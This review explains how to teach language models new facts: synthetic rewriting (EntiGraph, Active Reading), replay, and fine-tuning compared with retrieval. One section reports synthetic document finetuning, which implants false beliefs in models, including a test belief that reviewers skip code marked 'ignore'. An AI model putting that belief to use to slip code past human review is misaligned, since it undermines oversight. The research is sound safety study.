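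A second corpus gave a smaller gain. It was about 124,000 tokens of transcripts from 15 online lectures on subjects such as machine learning. The exam questions could have several right answers. Training on 32 million EntiGraph tokens raised accuracy from 48.26% to 53.87%. Models trained on only a few million tokens often failed to follow the answer format, so the team left them out.

### Summaries from memory

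The team also tested whether the model could use what it had learned without being given answer options. They trained it further on 250 million tokens of ordinary conversations, then asked it to summarise articles, given only each article's title and author. They did the same with the model trained on raw text.

The raw-text model often learned nothing about an article beyond its title. "Beach Scene" by Marshall King is a story about Purnie, an animal on another planet who can stop time. The raw-text model described it as a painting of people enjoying a day at the beach. The EntiGraph model wrote that Purnie stops time to explore the beach and meets explorers who want to capture him. This summary is mostly right, but it calls Purnie a young boy and leaves out his death.

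GPT-4 split each summary into claims, checked them against the article and marked which true claims mattered to the article's main message. The team then divided the counts by those for a human-written summary. When asked for a longer summary, the raw-text model made many more false claims and hardly any more important true ones. The EntiGraph model made more important true claims and only slightly more false ones, and its error rate was similar to that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

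The model could also compare what Plotz wrote about dentistry with what he wrote about the film *Fight Club*, although no generated passage discussed two articles together.

### How rewriting can help without adding facts

EntiGraph is supposed to add no facts to the articles, so Yang and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of how it could still raise accuracy. They assume that a document has V entities and states a direct relation from one to another with probability p = λ/V, so each entity has direct relations to λ others on average. A language model trained on the document memorises only the stated relations. If the document states how dentists relate to fluoride and how fluoride relates to enamel, the language model learns both relations but not how dentists relate to enamel.

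Each round of generation picks two entities at random and looks for the shortest chain of stated links from the first to the second. If there is a chain, the round generates text that directly relates the first entity to every other entity on it. If there is no chain, the round adds no text. For example, if a round picks dentists and enamel and finds a chain through fluoride, it generates a passage that relates dentists directly to enamel, and training on that passage supplies the missing direct link.

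Generation can therefore fill in only the pairs that a chain connects. In a large document, their share of all pairs is:

$$C = (1 - \rho)^2, \quad \text{where } \rho = e^{\lambda(\rho - 1)}$$

Here ρ is the probability that the chains leading out from an entity stop after a few steps, and it is the same for chains leading in. With an average of two links per entity, ρ is 0.203, so about 80% of entities can start a long chain and about 80% can end one. In 0.797² ≈ 63% of ordered pairs, the first entity can start a long chain and the second can end one. A document with 100 entities has 9,900 ordered pairs. About 200 of them appear directly in the text, and generation can raise this to about 6,300. The other 3,600 stay unknown however much text the generator writes. The 63% ceiling falls to 34% with an average of 1.5 links per entity and rises to 88% with three.

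The model also predicts the shape of the rise. Some pairs lie on many chains, so random choices soon cover them, while others lie on only one. The share of known pairs after t rounds is approximately:

$$\text{Acc}(t) = p + C\left(1 - \sum_{k} \mu(k)\left(1 - \frac{k}{V(V-1)}\right)^{t}\right)$$

where μ(k) is the share of connectable pairs that k different choices of two entities would fill in. The curve rises steeply at first, then roughly with the logarithm of t, and finally levels off. The team fitted a version with three exponential terms to the QuALITY results, where x is the number of synthetic tokens in millions:

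$$y(x) = 64.5 - 13.8 \times 0.9989^x - 8.5 \times 0.896^x - 3.9 \times 0.055^x$$

This gives about 43% for 1 million tokens, 48% for 10 million, 52% for 100 million and 56% for 455 million. Doubling the corpus to 910 million would add about 3 more points, and accuracy would never exceed 64.5%, however much text was added. The 64.5% is a share of exam questions and the 63% above is a share of pairs, so their closeness is a coincidence. The curve has seven adjustable numbers, so a close fit is only weak evidence that the explanation behind it is right.

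The mathematical model also doesn't explain why training on the raw text failed to raise accuracy at all, because it assumes that a language model learns every relation it reads. EntiGraph probably helps both by stating relations that the article only implies and by restating those it already contains in forms that the language model can use to answer questions. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

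### Where the 80% figure comes from

Yang and colleagues then compared training with retrieval. They cut the articles into short chunks, labelled each with the article's title and author, and used a search system from OpenAI to find the 128 chunks closest to each question. A program from Cohere then scored these chunks for relevance and picked the best ones for the prompt. A chunk from the right article was among the top eight for 99.63% of questions.

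| Model | Without the articles | With retrieved passages | With the whole article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 39.49% | 60.35% | – |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on EntiGraph text | 56.22% | 62.60% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.81% | – | 72.60% |
| GPT-4 | 51.30% | – | 86.09% |

Retrieval alone beat training alone by about 4 points, and using both added another 2.25 points. Training therefore contributed something that the retrieved passages did not supply, though the benefit was small.

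The team concluded from these numbers that EntiGraph provides 80% of the gain from having the source documents available, since training raised Llama 3's score by 16.73 points and retrieval raised it by 20.86. But retrieval's 60.35% is a low score to compare against, because it reflects how well a small model answers from a few short excerpts. Retrieval can also find the right article but miss the passage that contains the answer.

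The same 16.73 points are only 36% of the distance from 39.49% to the 86.09% that GPT-4 scores with the full document. This comparison is too harsh, because GPT-4 reasons better than an 8-billion-parameter model, and learning the articles would not close that gap. Measured against GPT-3.5 instead, the share is 51%. The fairest test would give Llama 3 8B the whole article. The 80% figure compares training with one retrieval system for one small model, and doesn't measure how much of the articles the model learned.

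### Cheaper training text

EntiGraph is expensive because the generator has to reread the whole article for every pair of entities. Generating questions and answers costs even more per token because each one is short. Yang and colleagues stopped after generating 28 million tokens of questions and answers, which cost over $5,000.

*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven fixed prompts instead of a graph to generate text. They ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, questions that require critical thinking, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. The text came from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that costs about a fiftieth as much to use as GPT-4 Turbo. Accuracy reached 57.03% with the same 265 texts and Llama 3 model, and the same token count of 455 million.

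That is 0.81 points above EntiGraph, or about 37 questions, so the two methods did about equally well. The cheap generator was also weaker than GPT-4 Turbo. With 27 million tokens of plain questions and answers, the trained model scored 47.47% using the cheap generator and 52.99% using GPT-4 Turbo. Increasing the cheap generator's questions and answers to 455 million tokens raised the score to only 52.33%. Active Reading, in which the generator first devises its own study strategies for each document, reached 51.75%.

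A stronger generator can also greatly reduce the amount of text needed. When GPT-4o wrote the text using the seven prompts, the model reached 55.49% with 27 million tokens, almost as high as with EntiGraph and 17 times as many tokens. Together with the results at full size, this suggests that EntiGraph's graph is one way to get varied text and that a handful of well-chosen prompts works as well.

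Ovadia and colleagues train the model on pairs of requests and answers instead of plain text. GPT-4o mini lists the entities in a document, extracts every fact it can find about each one, and goes over the document twice more for facts it missed. It makes sure each fact names its entity, removes duplicates and writes several paraphrases. A program then makes each paraphrase the answer to a simple request such as "Tell me a fact about [entity]." The model trains on these pairs and general instructions in a single stage.

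They tested this on 23 invented companies, each with an overview, a product catalogue and a financial report, and on two sets of real questions. All the questions were open-ended, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly.

| Training | Invented companies | Obscure Wikipedia facts | News questions that combine several articles | The same news questions, with the right articles in the prompt |
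|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 13.2 | 22.4 | 70.7 |
| Raw text | 4.2 | 40.5 | 45.0 | 66.1 |
| 100 paraphrases of each document | 17.7 | 49.2 | 41.2 | 66.7 |
| EntiGraph method | 53.5 | 73.4 | 50.6 | 69.0 |
| Facts as instructions | 81.8 | 76.8 | 56.5 | 80.0 |

The first column, for the invented companies, is the closest match to a company's private files, because the model can't have seen any of these facts. Training on raw text failed almost completely there, as it did on QuALITY. It worked better on the Wikipedia facts, some of which the model had probably seen in pretraining. For the invented companies, a hundred paraphrases of each document helped little, but a few paraphrases of each extracted fact were enough, and accuracy began to level off at about three. Stating each fact with its subject seems to provide much of the benefit that varied wording provides elsewhere.

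Training on facts as instructions also improved the model's score at answering from articles in its prompt by 9.3 points (last column), while training on plain text did not improve it and sometimes lowered it. Training on facts as instructions reduced the school mathematics score by only 1.9 points, to 75.7%.

The test favours this method in some ways. GPT-4o wrote the companies' documents and the questions about them, and such questions tend to ask for single stated details, which a list of facts contains. Many QuALITY questions ask about motives or an author's opinion, and Ovadia and colleagues did not test their method on them. Their EntiGraph model also scored much better on the companies before its separate round of instruction training, so part of the gap comes from that round rather than from the generated text. Facts as instructions would probably work better for an organisation whose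 staff mostly look up specifications. The evidence for varied prose is stronger when an organisation needs summaries or interpretation.

Neither EntiGraph nor the seven prompts relates one document to another, which may matter more for manuals than for unconnected short stories. *Synthesize-on-Graph* (2025) reports that, on news questions that combine several articles, EntiGraph's text stopped raising accuracy once it exceeded 1.5 times the size of the source, while text that linked entities across articles kept raising it. On QuALITY, where the stories share almost nothing, the cross-document method did slightly worse than EntiGraph. Tang and colleagues got better results from EntiGraph on multi-article news questions. It raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 73.16% to 84.31%, and their seven prompts raised it to 88.36%. It is therefore unclear how much a generator gains from reading several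 documents at once.

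## Generated study material: from a small set of Wikipedia articles to all of them

Tang and colleagues wrote their seven prompts by hand, drawing on research into how people learn. In Active Reading, a method from Meta, the language model chooses the study methods itself. It proposes ways of studying a particular document, then uses each one to write new training text. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) tried this first on the few thousand Wikipedia articles containing the answers to a set of obscure questions, then on all six million articles.

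### How the model studies a document

The first prompt contains a document and a request for strategies, specific to that document, for remembering everything in it. For the article on the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, the strategies included making a timeline of the winners, writing a song with their names and linking each winner to something familiar. The second prompt contains the document, one strategy and an instruction to apply it. The results included a verse about Lawrence Fogel winning in 2006 and a note connecting John Hopfield, the 2009 winner, with the Hopfield network. Lee and colleagues would call these texts auxiliary views. Linking winners to familiar things encourages the model to add facts from its own memory, so an organisation would have to check the output.

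In a second version, the prompt specifies the upcoming test, such as a trivia competition. The model first lists questions that cover all the information in the document, then writes a general strategy for memorising the answer to each kind of question.

Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters wrote its own training text. For each method, it produced about 4 billion words and trained for 20,000 steps, with 10% general web text mixed in. The first test had 3,449 SimpleQA questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. The second was FinanceBench, with 10,231 questions about the financial filings of listed companies. Some only require finding a piece of information in a filing, while others need calculation or reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o marked correct.

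| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Finance, finding information | Finance, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.42 | 3.93 | 6.00 |
| The original documents, repeated | 15.92 | 18.43 | 10.49 |
| Paraphrases | 25.74 | 43.87 | 17.64 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.87 | 44.23 | 17.16 |
| Active Reading, general prompt | 63.33 | 66.18 | 26.83 |
| Active Reading, prompt that describes the test | 66.25 | 61.49 | 25.16 |
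| None, with the right document in the prompt | 65.85 | 84.71 | 44.36 |
| None, 70-billion-parameter chat model with the right document | 90.55 | 92.49 | 57.43 |

On the Wikipedia questions, the trained model did as well from memory as the untrained model did when given the article. That is a low bar, because the untrained model is a plain text predictor and missed a third of the questions even with the article, while the larger chat model missed fewer than a tenth. The team tested each model every 2,000 steps and reported its best score, which slightly inflates the results for every trained model.

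On the finance questions, the trained model still scored well below the untrained model given the document. The gap was 18.5 points on questions that only ask for information and 17.5 points on all questions, so missing knowledge must explain part of it, although Lin and colleagues attribute it to questions that need reasoning. Filings contain many similar figures for different years and companies, which a model may easily confuse.

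Active Reading did worse on QuALITY than the fixed prompts of Tang and colleagues, who suspect that the strategies a model devises are weaker than carefully written ones. The method has at least been used beyond trivia. *EVE* (2026) describes an Earth-observation model whose developers used Active Reading to generate documents in their field.

### Variety or coverage

Paraphrases and generated questions stopped raising accuracy well before 4 billion words, while Active Reading was still improving at that point. Active Reading produces longer texts, but its advantage doesn't seem to come from their containing more of the answers. For 100 of the Wikipedia questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether each piece of generated text was enough to answer the question. With about 75 pieces of text per article, every method's output could answer most of the questions. Generated questions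 and answers covered slightly more of them than Active Reading did, yet training on them produced a score 18 points lower.

The team then measured variety with self-BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a text shares with others generated from the same article. A lower score means more variety. Paraphrases resembled each other closely even when there were only a few, and so did sets of questions and answers. Active Reading's texts overlapped much less, and the version that described the test produced the most varied text.

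So all the training text contained the answers, and the most effective methods were also the most varied. This is good evidence against coverage as the explanation but weaker evidence for variety, because the four methods differ in many other ways, such as length and format.

Tang and colleagues found a related pattern in SEAL, a method that uses reinforcement learning to reward the generator when a model trained on its text answers questions correctly. At small scale, this text teaches more per token than text from ordinary prompts, but as the amount grows, the generator's outputs become too similar and the benefit shrinks. Accuracy also depends on the amount of text. SEAL's developers used only five generated texts per passage, which gave 58.2% accuracy on questions about 200 Wikipedia passages, while 27 texts per passage gave 70.74%.

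### The results for a larger model

Lin and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia experiment with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They report that it scored 75.76% untrained and 77.14% after Active Reading, a gain of only 1.38 points. The untrained score looks wrong, because the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 7.42%, and elsewhere in the same paper the 405-billion-parameter Llama scores only 17.1% on the full set of SimpleQA questions.

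The 75.76% is probably the score with the right article in the prompt, because it lies between the 65.85% that the 8-billion-parameter model reached that way and the chat model's 90.55%. The paper does not explain the number, and Lin and colleagues left it unchanged in the 2026 conference version. It would be unwise to use it to judge the gains in larger models.

The same results suggest that each model learns best from text it wrote itself. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.25% with its own text and 62.26% with the larger model's. The larger model scored 77.14% with its own text and 71.52% with the smaller model's. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it already understands. On QuALITY, however, Yang and colleagues got better results when a stronger model wrote the text, and so did Tang's team. Gaps of about four and six points on one test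 are not enough to outweigh those findings.

### Recall falls as the corpus grows

The articles behind the test questions are only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. Adding generated text about 4 and then 16 times as many other articles made the model recall far fewer of the target facts, although the larger set was still less than 2% of Wikipedia. If these runs were equally long, the model would have read less about each target article, which would explain part of the drop.

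The team then raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 0.00001 to 0.0003. They suspected that small steps leave the model too close to its starting point to store many new facts. Larger steps also damage the model's existing abilities, so the team added much more general pretraining text to restore them.

The experiments kept the amount of training on the target articles fixed at the equivalent of 5,000 steps and varied everything else.

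| Text about the target articles | Text about other Wikipedia articles | General pretraining text | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 6,250 |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 12,500 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 25,000 |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 50,000 |
| 5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 100,000 |
| 2.5% | 48.75% | 48.75% | 200,000 |

Models trained on intermediate mixes did badly on both the target questions and Natural Questions, which the team used to check whether the models were losing older knowledge. Both scores recovered as the share of general text approached half. The model then recalled the target facts about as well as one trained only on the target material, even though it had read the same amount about those facts and far more about other things.

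This design can't show that the general text was responsible, because the share of other Wikipedia articles rose along with it. The longest run had 32 times as many steps as the shortest, so the extra training alone may have helped. In the experiments on invented people, a model trained with replay also lost many facts at first and recovered some of them later.

### Why general text might help

Lin and colleagues leave the cause open. One of their two suggestions is that the general text may restore a basic ability that the model needs for answering questions and that the larger steps had damaged. One of the wrong answers suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Asked who received the Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the model trained on the 40% mix named Geoffrey Hinton. The answer is sensible and comes from the right article, but Hinton won the award in a different year.

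The other idea is that narrow training reduces a model's plasticity (its capacity to absorb new information) and that varied text restores it. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work on "knowledge entropy decay". According to that work, a model draws on a narrower range of its stored memories as pretraining goes on, which makes new facts harder to add. Chang and colleagues' results fit this poorly, because OLMo gained about as much from a new document late in pretraining as early on.

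Other studies have found that replay helps models learn new material as well as retain old material. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), models trained on several tasks in turn, and researchers measured the loss on each task right after training on it, before later tasks could cause forgetting. For a model with 6 billion parameters, the average loss was 1.47 without replay, 1.08 with 25% replay and 0.97 with 50%. This supports the plasticity idea, though a lower loss does not guarantee better recall of facts. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar benefit, which *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes as learning a target subject from less data.

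*Forgetting in Language Models* also cites evidence that too much replay limits what a model can learn. In experiments with invented biographies, *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that a 10% share of replay was enough to preserve a substantial part of the old knowledge. In the small Wikipedia experiment, which used a low learning rate, Lin and colleagues found that leaving out all the general text raised accuracy by a couple of points. An organisation with a few hundred documents and a low learning rate may therefore need little general text, while one that trains on a large archive at a high learning rate probably needs a lot.

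### All of Wikipedia

For the final model, WikiExpert, the team generated 1 trillion tokens about all six million articles. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on this text and 1 trillion tokens of general text, four times each, for 8 trillion tokens in total. That is more than half the number of tokens used in the entire pretraining of strong open models. The table compares WikiExpert's closed-book accuracy with that of other models.

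| Model | Parameters | SimpleQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 7.3% | 29.0% | 64.3% |
| WikiExpert | 8 billion | 23.5% | 31.2% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 17.1% | 41.5% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 24.9% | 40.0% | 82.9% |

On the obscure facts in SimpleQA, WikiExpert beat a Llama model fifty times its size. It gained much less on the more ordinary questions in the other two tests, where the large models still scored far higher. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 54.4% to 48.6%, and on short programming problems from 48.0% to 39.4%, although half of its training was on general text. On eight other tests of general ability, its scores changed by about three points or less.

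Lin and colleagues reached 66% on the Wikipedia questions with the small corpus, so 23.5% is a large drop. The tests differ, because SimpleQA also includes questions whose sources lie outside Wikipedia. WikiExpert also trained on fewer tokens per article. One trillion tokens over six million articles is about 170,000 tokens each, or 670,000 over four passes. If the small corpus had about 6,000 articles, its model trained on about 1.6 million tokens per article.

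Model capacity may also matter here, though it did not for a few hundred documents. English Wikipedia has roughly 5 billion words, or over 6 billion tokens. At 2.9 bits of new information per token, the figure assumed earlier for the articles and books, it holds about 18 billion bits. An 8-billion-parameter model can store about 16 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, and it needs some of them for everything else. Wikipedia contains less new information than this estimate because Llama was already pretrained on it, but the two numbers are close enough that perfect recall looks unlikely at this size.

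### Implanting invented facts

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, have also found out how much text it takes to implant a fact. They want to control what a model believes, for example to replace its knowledge of how to make a poison with false instructions. They say a model believes a claim if it acts as if the claim were true.

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Anthropic researchers use to get a model to believe a claim. They start with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, such as one where bakers bake cakes at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, thinks of specific examples, writes them and revises them. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these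 documents, usually with one pass over 40,000 of them. The model adopted most of the claims but not the most absurd ones.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents the method needs. They taught Llama 3.3 70B one claim at a time with low-rank adapters, using 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, along with an equal number of ordinary web texts. The model typically began to treat the claim as true at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible claims needed more. EntiGraph's average of 1.7 million tokens per article falls within this range, although Yang and colleagues were working on a different problem. Generating 40,000 documents for one claim cost between $16 and $80, depending on the model that wrote them.

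An organisation would probably need fewer documents than this to teach a model a single fact from a manual, because most of the claims contradicted something the model already knew, and each came with several paragraphs of supporting detail. Slocum and colleagues also found that the model learned the plausible claims about as well from a smaller set of documents, repeated to keep the number of training steps the same. But for an implausible claim, that human reviewers skip any code marked with a comment telling them to ignore it, belief fell from 80% to 50% when the training set had 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000.

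The team also tested variety directly, which Lin and colleagues had not done. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts produced them. With the fewest prompts, the training text consisted only of paraphrases of the original description. Variety made a large difference when the model had to use the claim, for example in writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, but little when the team asked the model about the claim directly.

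In the Active Reading experiments, by contrast, paraphrases did much worse than varied text even on direct questions. SimpleQA is the harder test because it requires an exact name or date, while Slocum's team checked only whether an answer agreed with the false version or the true one. In both studies, paraphrases fell short on more demanding tests.

Slocum and colleagues found that documents worked better when they stated the claim plainly and stayed consistent with the description. Making them look realistic mattered much less, and attributing the claim to well-known institutions had no effect. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents taught the model about as well as the same number of tokens of real news reports on events after its training cutoff.

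### Facts that stay hidden or come up everywhere

In this method, unlike in WikiExpert, the web texts are mixed in to keep the model from bringing up the implanted claim where it does not belong. One of Slocum's models, trained without them, learned that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in clinical trials. When asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy, it mentioned treatments like Relyvrio. Mixing in web text reduced this problem, and so did starting every synthetic document with a marker that the training loss ignored. Models trained with the marker learned to bring up the claim mainly after it, but still answered direct questions as if the claim were true.

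Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had the opposite problem. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes how the lab's models answered direct questions about implanted facts but ignored the facts while working on tasks. The researchers stopped using the marker, left out the web text in some experiments, and wrote documents closer to the situation in which the model would need the fact. If a model had to apply a European rule while rewriting a program, documents about rewriting that kind of program worked better than general ones about the rule. A company could likewise generate some of its training text as support tickets.

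Apollo's standard recipe uses about 9,600 longer documents, totaling 20.5 million tokens, which is almost the same as Slocum's total. With that total held fixed, three passes over fewer documents often worked better than one pass over more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 10,000 documents per fact for its standard models. Anthropic now applies the method to Claude, using documents that reflect the principles it wants Claude to follow.

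Generating that much text makes variety hard to maintain. Apollo's researchers found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in their synthetic data. They fixed this by putting randomly generated names into the prompts and listing names and phrases for the generator to avoid.

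## Training compared with retrieval

With retrieval, a model doesn't have to store anything new, so forgetting isn't a problem. But retrieval can fail in other ways, mostly before the model starts to answer.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system, built to answer questions about events in 2024. The system first splits the documents into chunks of 1,000 tokens. Each chunk repeats the last 300 tokens of the one before, so that a sentence at a boundary stays whole in at least one of them.

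Splitting documents into chunks for retrieval can separate a fact from its subject. The sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" does not mention *Oppenheimer*, so a chunk from the middle of the film's article may not match a question about the film. The missing name also makes the fact hard to learn through training. The EntiGraph team avoided the retrieval problem by labelling every chunk with its article's title and author.

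Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, so that texts about similar subjects have similar vectors. Because one vector represents the whole chunk, a page that lists thirty settings may match a question about any one of them only weakly. The model is also likely to handle product codes and abbreviations poorly if it has never seen them. The system stores the vectors in an index so that it can search them quickly. If someone replaces a manual but forgets to update the index, the system keeps finding the old version.

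When a question q arrives, the embedding model E turns it into a vector too, and the system scores each chunk d by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

$$s(q, d) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(d)}{\|E(q)\| \, \|E(d)\|}$$

The Irvine system keeps the 20 chunks with the highest scores. A chunk can resemble the question without answering it, and the system fails on a question that needs several passages if the search misses any of them. If a search finds each necessary passage 80% of the time and its misses are independent, it finds two out of two passages 64% of the time and four out of four 41% of the time.

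A second model, the reranker, then reads the question together with each of the 20 chunks and picks the best four. This is more accurate than comparing vectors but too slow to do for every chunk in the store. A reranker can discard the right chunk, and it can't bring back one that the search missed.

Finally, the language model receives the four chunks, the question and an instruction to answer only from the text provided. It may overlook a passage in the middle of a long prompt, answer from what it learned in pretraining even when a passage contradicts it, or take its answer from an irrelevant passage.

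Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give figures that separate search errors from answering errors. They asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 300 questions from HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. It answered 20.3% correctly with no passages, 34.7% with the top three passages from a BM25 search and 67.3% with the right passages. Search errors therefore removed about 70% of the possible gain, and the model still got a third of the questions wrong with the right passages. On a similar test, 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy fell slightly from 25.0% with no passages to 22.7% with the passages from the search, but rose to 57.0% with the right passages.

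### Four comparisons

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later comparisons. It came from the Microsoft group that went on to develop training on facts as instructions. The group took three models with 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Orca 2) and collected Wikipedia articles on anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory. They either continued pretraining each model on the articles for up to five passes or let the original model search them. Each model took a multiple-choice test on each subject, with and without five sample questions, which gives 30 comparisons.

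Retrieval beat continued pretraining in 28 of the 30 comparisons. Average accuracy was 54.0% for the original models, 55.4% after training and 60.1% with retrieval. The retrieval scores are a little too high, because the team tried one to five chunks per question and reported whichever number scored best on the test itself. With no sample questions in the prompt, Mistral scored 61.5% on anatomy with one chunk, 68.1% with two and 62.2% with five. The team found no rule for choosing the number in advance.

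Much of this material was surely in the models' pretraining data. To test new knowledge, the team used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia pages about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Original | Trained on the articles | Trained on the articles and ten paraphrases | Original, with retrieval | Trained with paraphrases, with retrieval |
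|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 | 82.6 |

Accuracy rose with every paraphrase the team added, but training remained far less accurate than retrieval. This training also made the models worse at using retrieved passages, whereas training on EntiGraph's text slightly improved that ability. The test suits retrieval well because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single chunk in the retrieval store. The training was also weak, since ten paraphrases are very few by the standards of later work.

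Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 and tested it with 468 open-ended questions about them. Training on the articles alone helped only modestly. They then had a language model rewrite each article up to 40 times, in the three paraphrase styles that the EntiGraph team had used and as questions and answers. After training on all four styles, the model did about as well from memory as the original model did with a retrieved article, and scored only a few points below the original model with the right article in its prompt.

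GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and some of the training text, so part of this result may come from similarities between the two. Without the question-and-answer style, the trained model only approached the weaker of the two retrieval systems, which searched for 512-token chunks and put the best five in the prompt. The other system retrieved a single whole article and did clearly better, so it makes sense for a company with short documents to try retrieving whole documents first. Finding the right article among 117 is easy, though, and whole-document search would probably do less well in a large archive.

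The same study found that retrieval lowered accuracy on questions unrelated to the documents, which tests on the documents alone would miss. The team tested general knowledge and common sense with the search system on, so every question came with a news article in front of it. This lowered accuracy more than any of the training methods except one. A working system needs some way to recognise questions that its documents don't cover.

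Of the four teams, only the Irvine team reported that training beat retrieval. Its multiple-choice questions had four options each and required combining two or more facts about events in 2024. Llama 2 scored 27.8% before training, 32.9% after continued pretraining, 67.2% with retrieval and 83.2% after supervised fine-tuning on questions about the events. The four results ranked in the same order for the other two models.

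The 83.2% is probably not a fair measure of what the model learned about the events. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same 200-token passages. The fine-tuned model also had a classifier in place of its usual output, and the team trained only low-rank adapters in its attention layers. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of a different model, it learned 1% of the new facts. If the same holds here, the fine-tuned model may have learned to recognise a correct option from the way language models write such questions. Testing it on events left out of the training questions would settle this. The same adapters may explain why continued pretraining did badly, so the study's most reliable finding is the gain from retrieval. However, the retrieval task was easy, because one short passage contained all the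 facts needed for each question.

Many organisations can't train a leading model themselves but can pay its developer to fine-tune it. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how well five models from OpenAI and Google could use new facts after training through such services. The experiment did not include retrieval. The researchers trained the models on questions with answers, including 50 about news from September 2024 and 150 about 25 invented people, for up to 30 passes.

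OpenAI's models memorised 91 to 100% of these answers. When the researchers reworded the news questions, GPT-4o mini still got 98% right, but GPT-3.5 Turbo got 66% and GPT-4o got 56%. On the invented people, the scores were 89%, 35% and 19%, in the same order. One question was how many degrees Fahrenheit the first-pitch temperature was at Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024. After training, GPT-4o correctly answered 103, but it answered 93 when the researchers asked for the temperature "for the first pitch". When they kept the original wording and changed the year to one in the future, it answered 103 again.

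Updating old knowledge was harder. The researchers tried to teach the models new names for functions in a programming library that the models already knew. The best model, one of three from OpenAI, used the new names correctly in 18% of coding tasks, and the other two did so in 6%. Google's Gemini 1.5 models learned almost nothing in any of the tests. These models date from 2024, and the researchers used the services' default settings, so newer services may do better. Still, the result on updates is a reason for an organisation whose manuals change to be wary of training, since a retrieval system needs only the new version of the document.

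### Why the same text works better in the prompt

Several things differ at once in these comparisons, such as search quality and the amount of training text. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed most of these differences in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same statements either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, then asked it the same questions.

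One dataset was Berglund's invented celebrities. With all the statements in its prompt, the model picked the right name from four options for nearly every reversed question. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, which is worse than guessing, because it always preferred names that had appeared as answers during training. The team also invented a world of 110 categories of animals and objects, described in nonsense words such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. From "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony", the model had to conclude that gruds are rony. It did better on such conclusions, and on reversals, with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. The model did poorly with both methods when the documents gave only a category's parent and it had to infer everything else.

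Lampinen and colleagues describe this difference without fully explaining it, but the way transformers look up facts suggests a reason. When a passage is in the prompt, attention can go from the words of the question to any word in the passage, so the model can find the name from the description as easily as the description from the name. A fact in the weights is available only through the cues that training linked to it, as in the case of Anya's employer. The model also has the question when it reads a passage in the prompt, while during training it has to store the passage before it gets any question.

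Shrinking a model also harms its recall of facts from training more than its ability to use information in the prompt. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared models of different sizes and also removed weights from trained models. Cutting parameters by more than 30% significantly reduced recall of facts from pretraining, but models kept most of their ability to use information in the prompt after cuts of 60 to 70%. A small model that an organisation can afford to run is therefore better suited to using documents in its prompt than to recalling facts from training.

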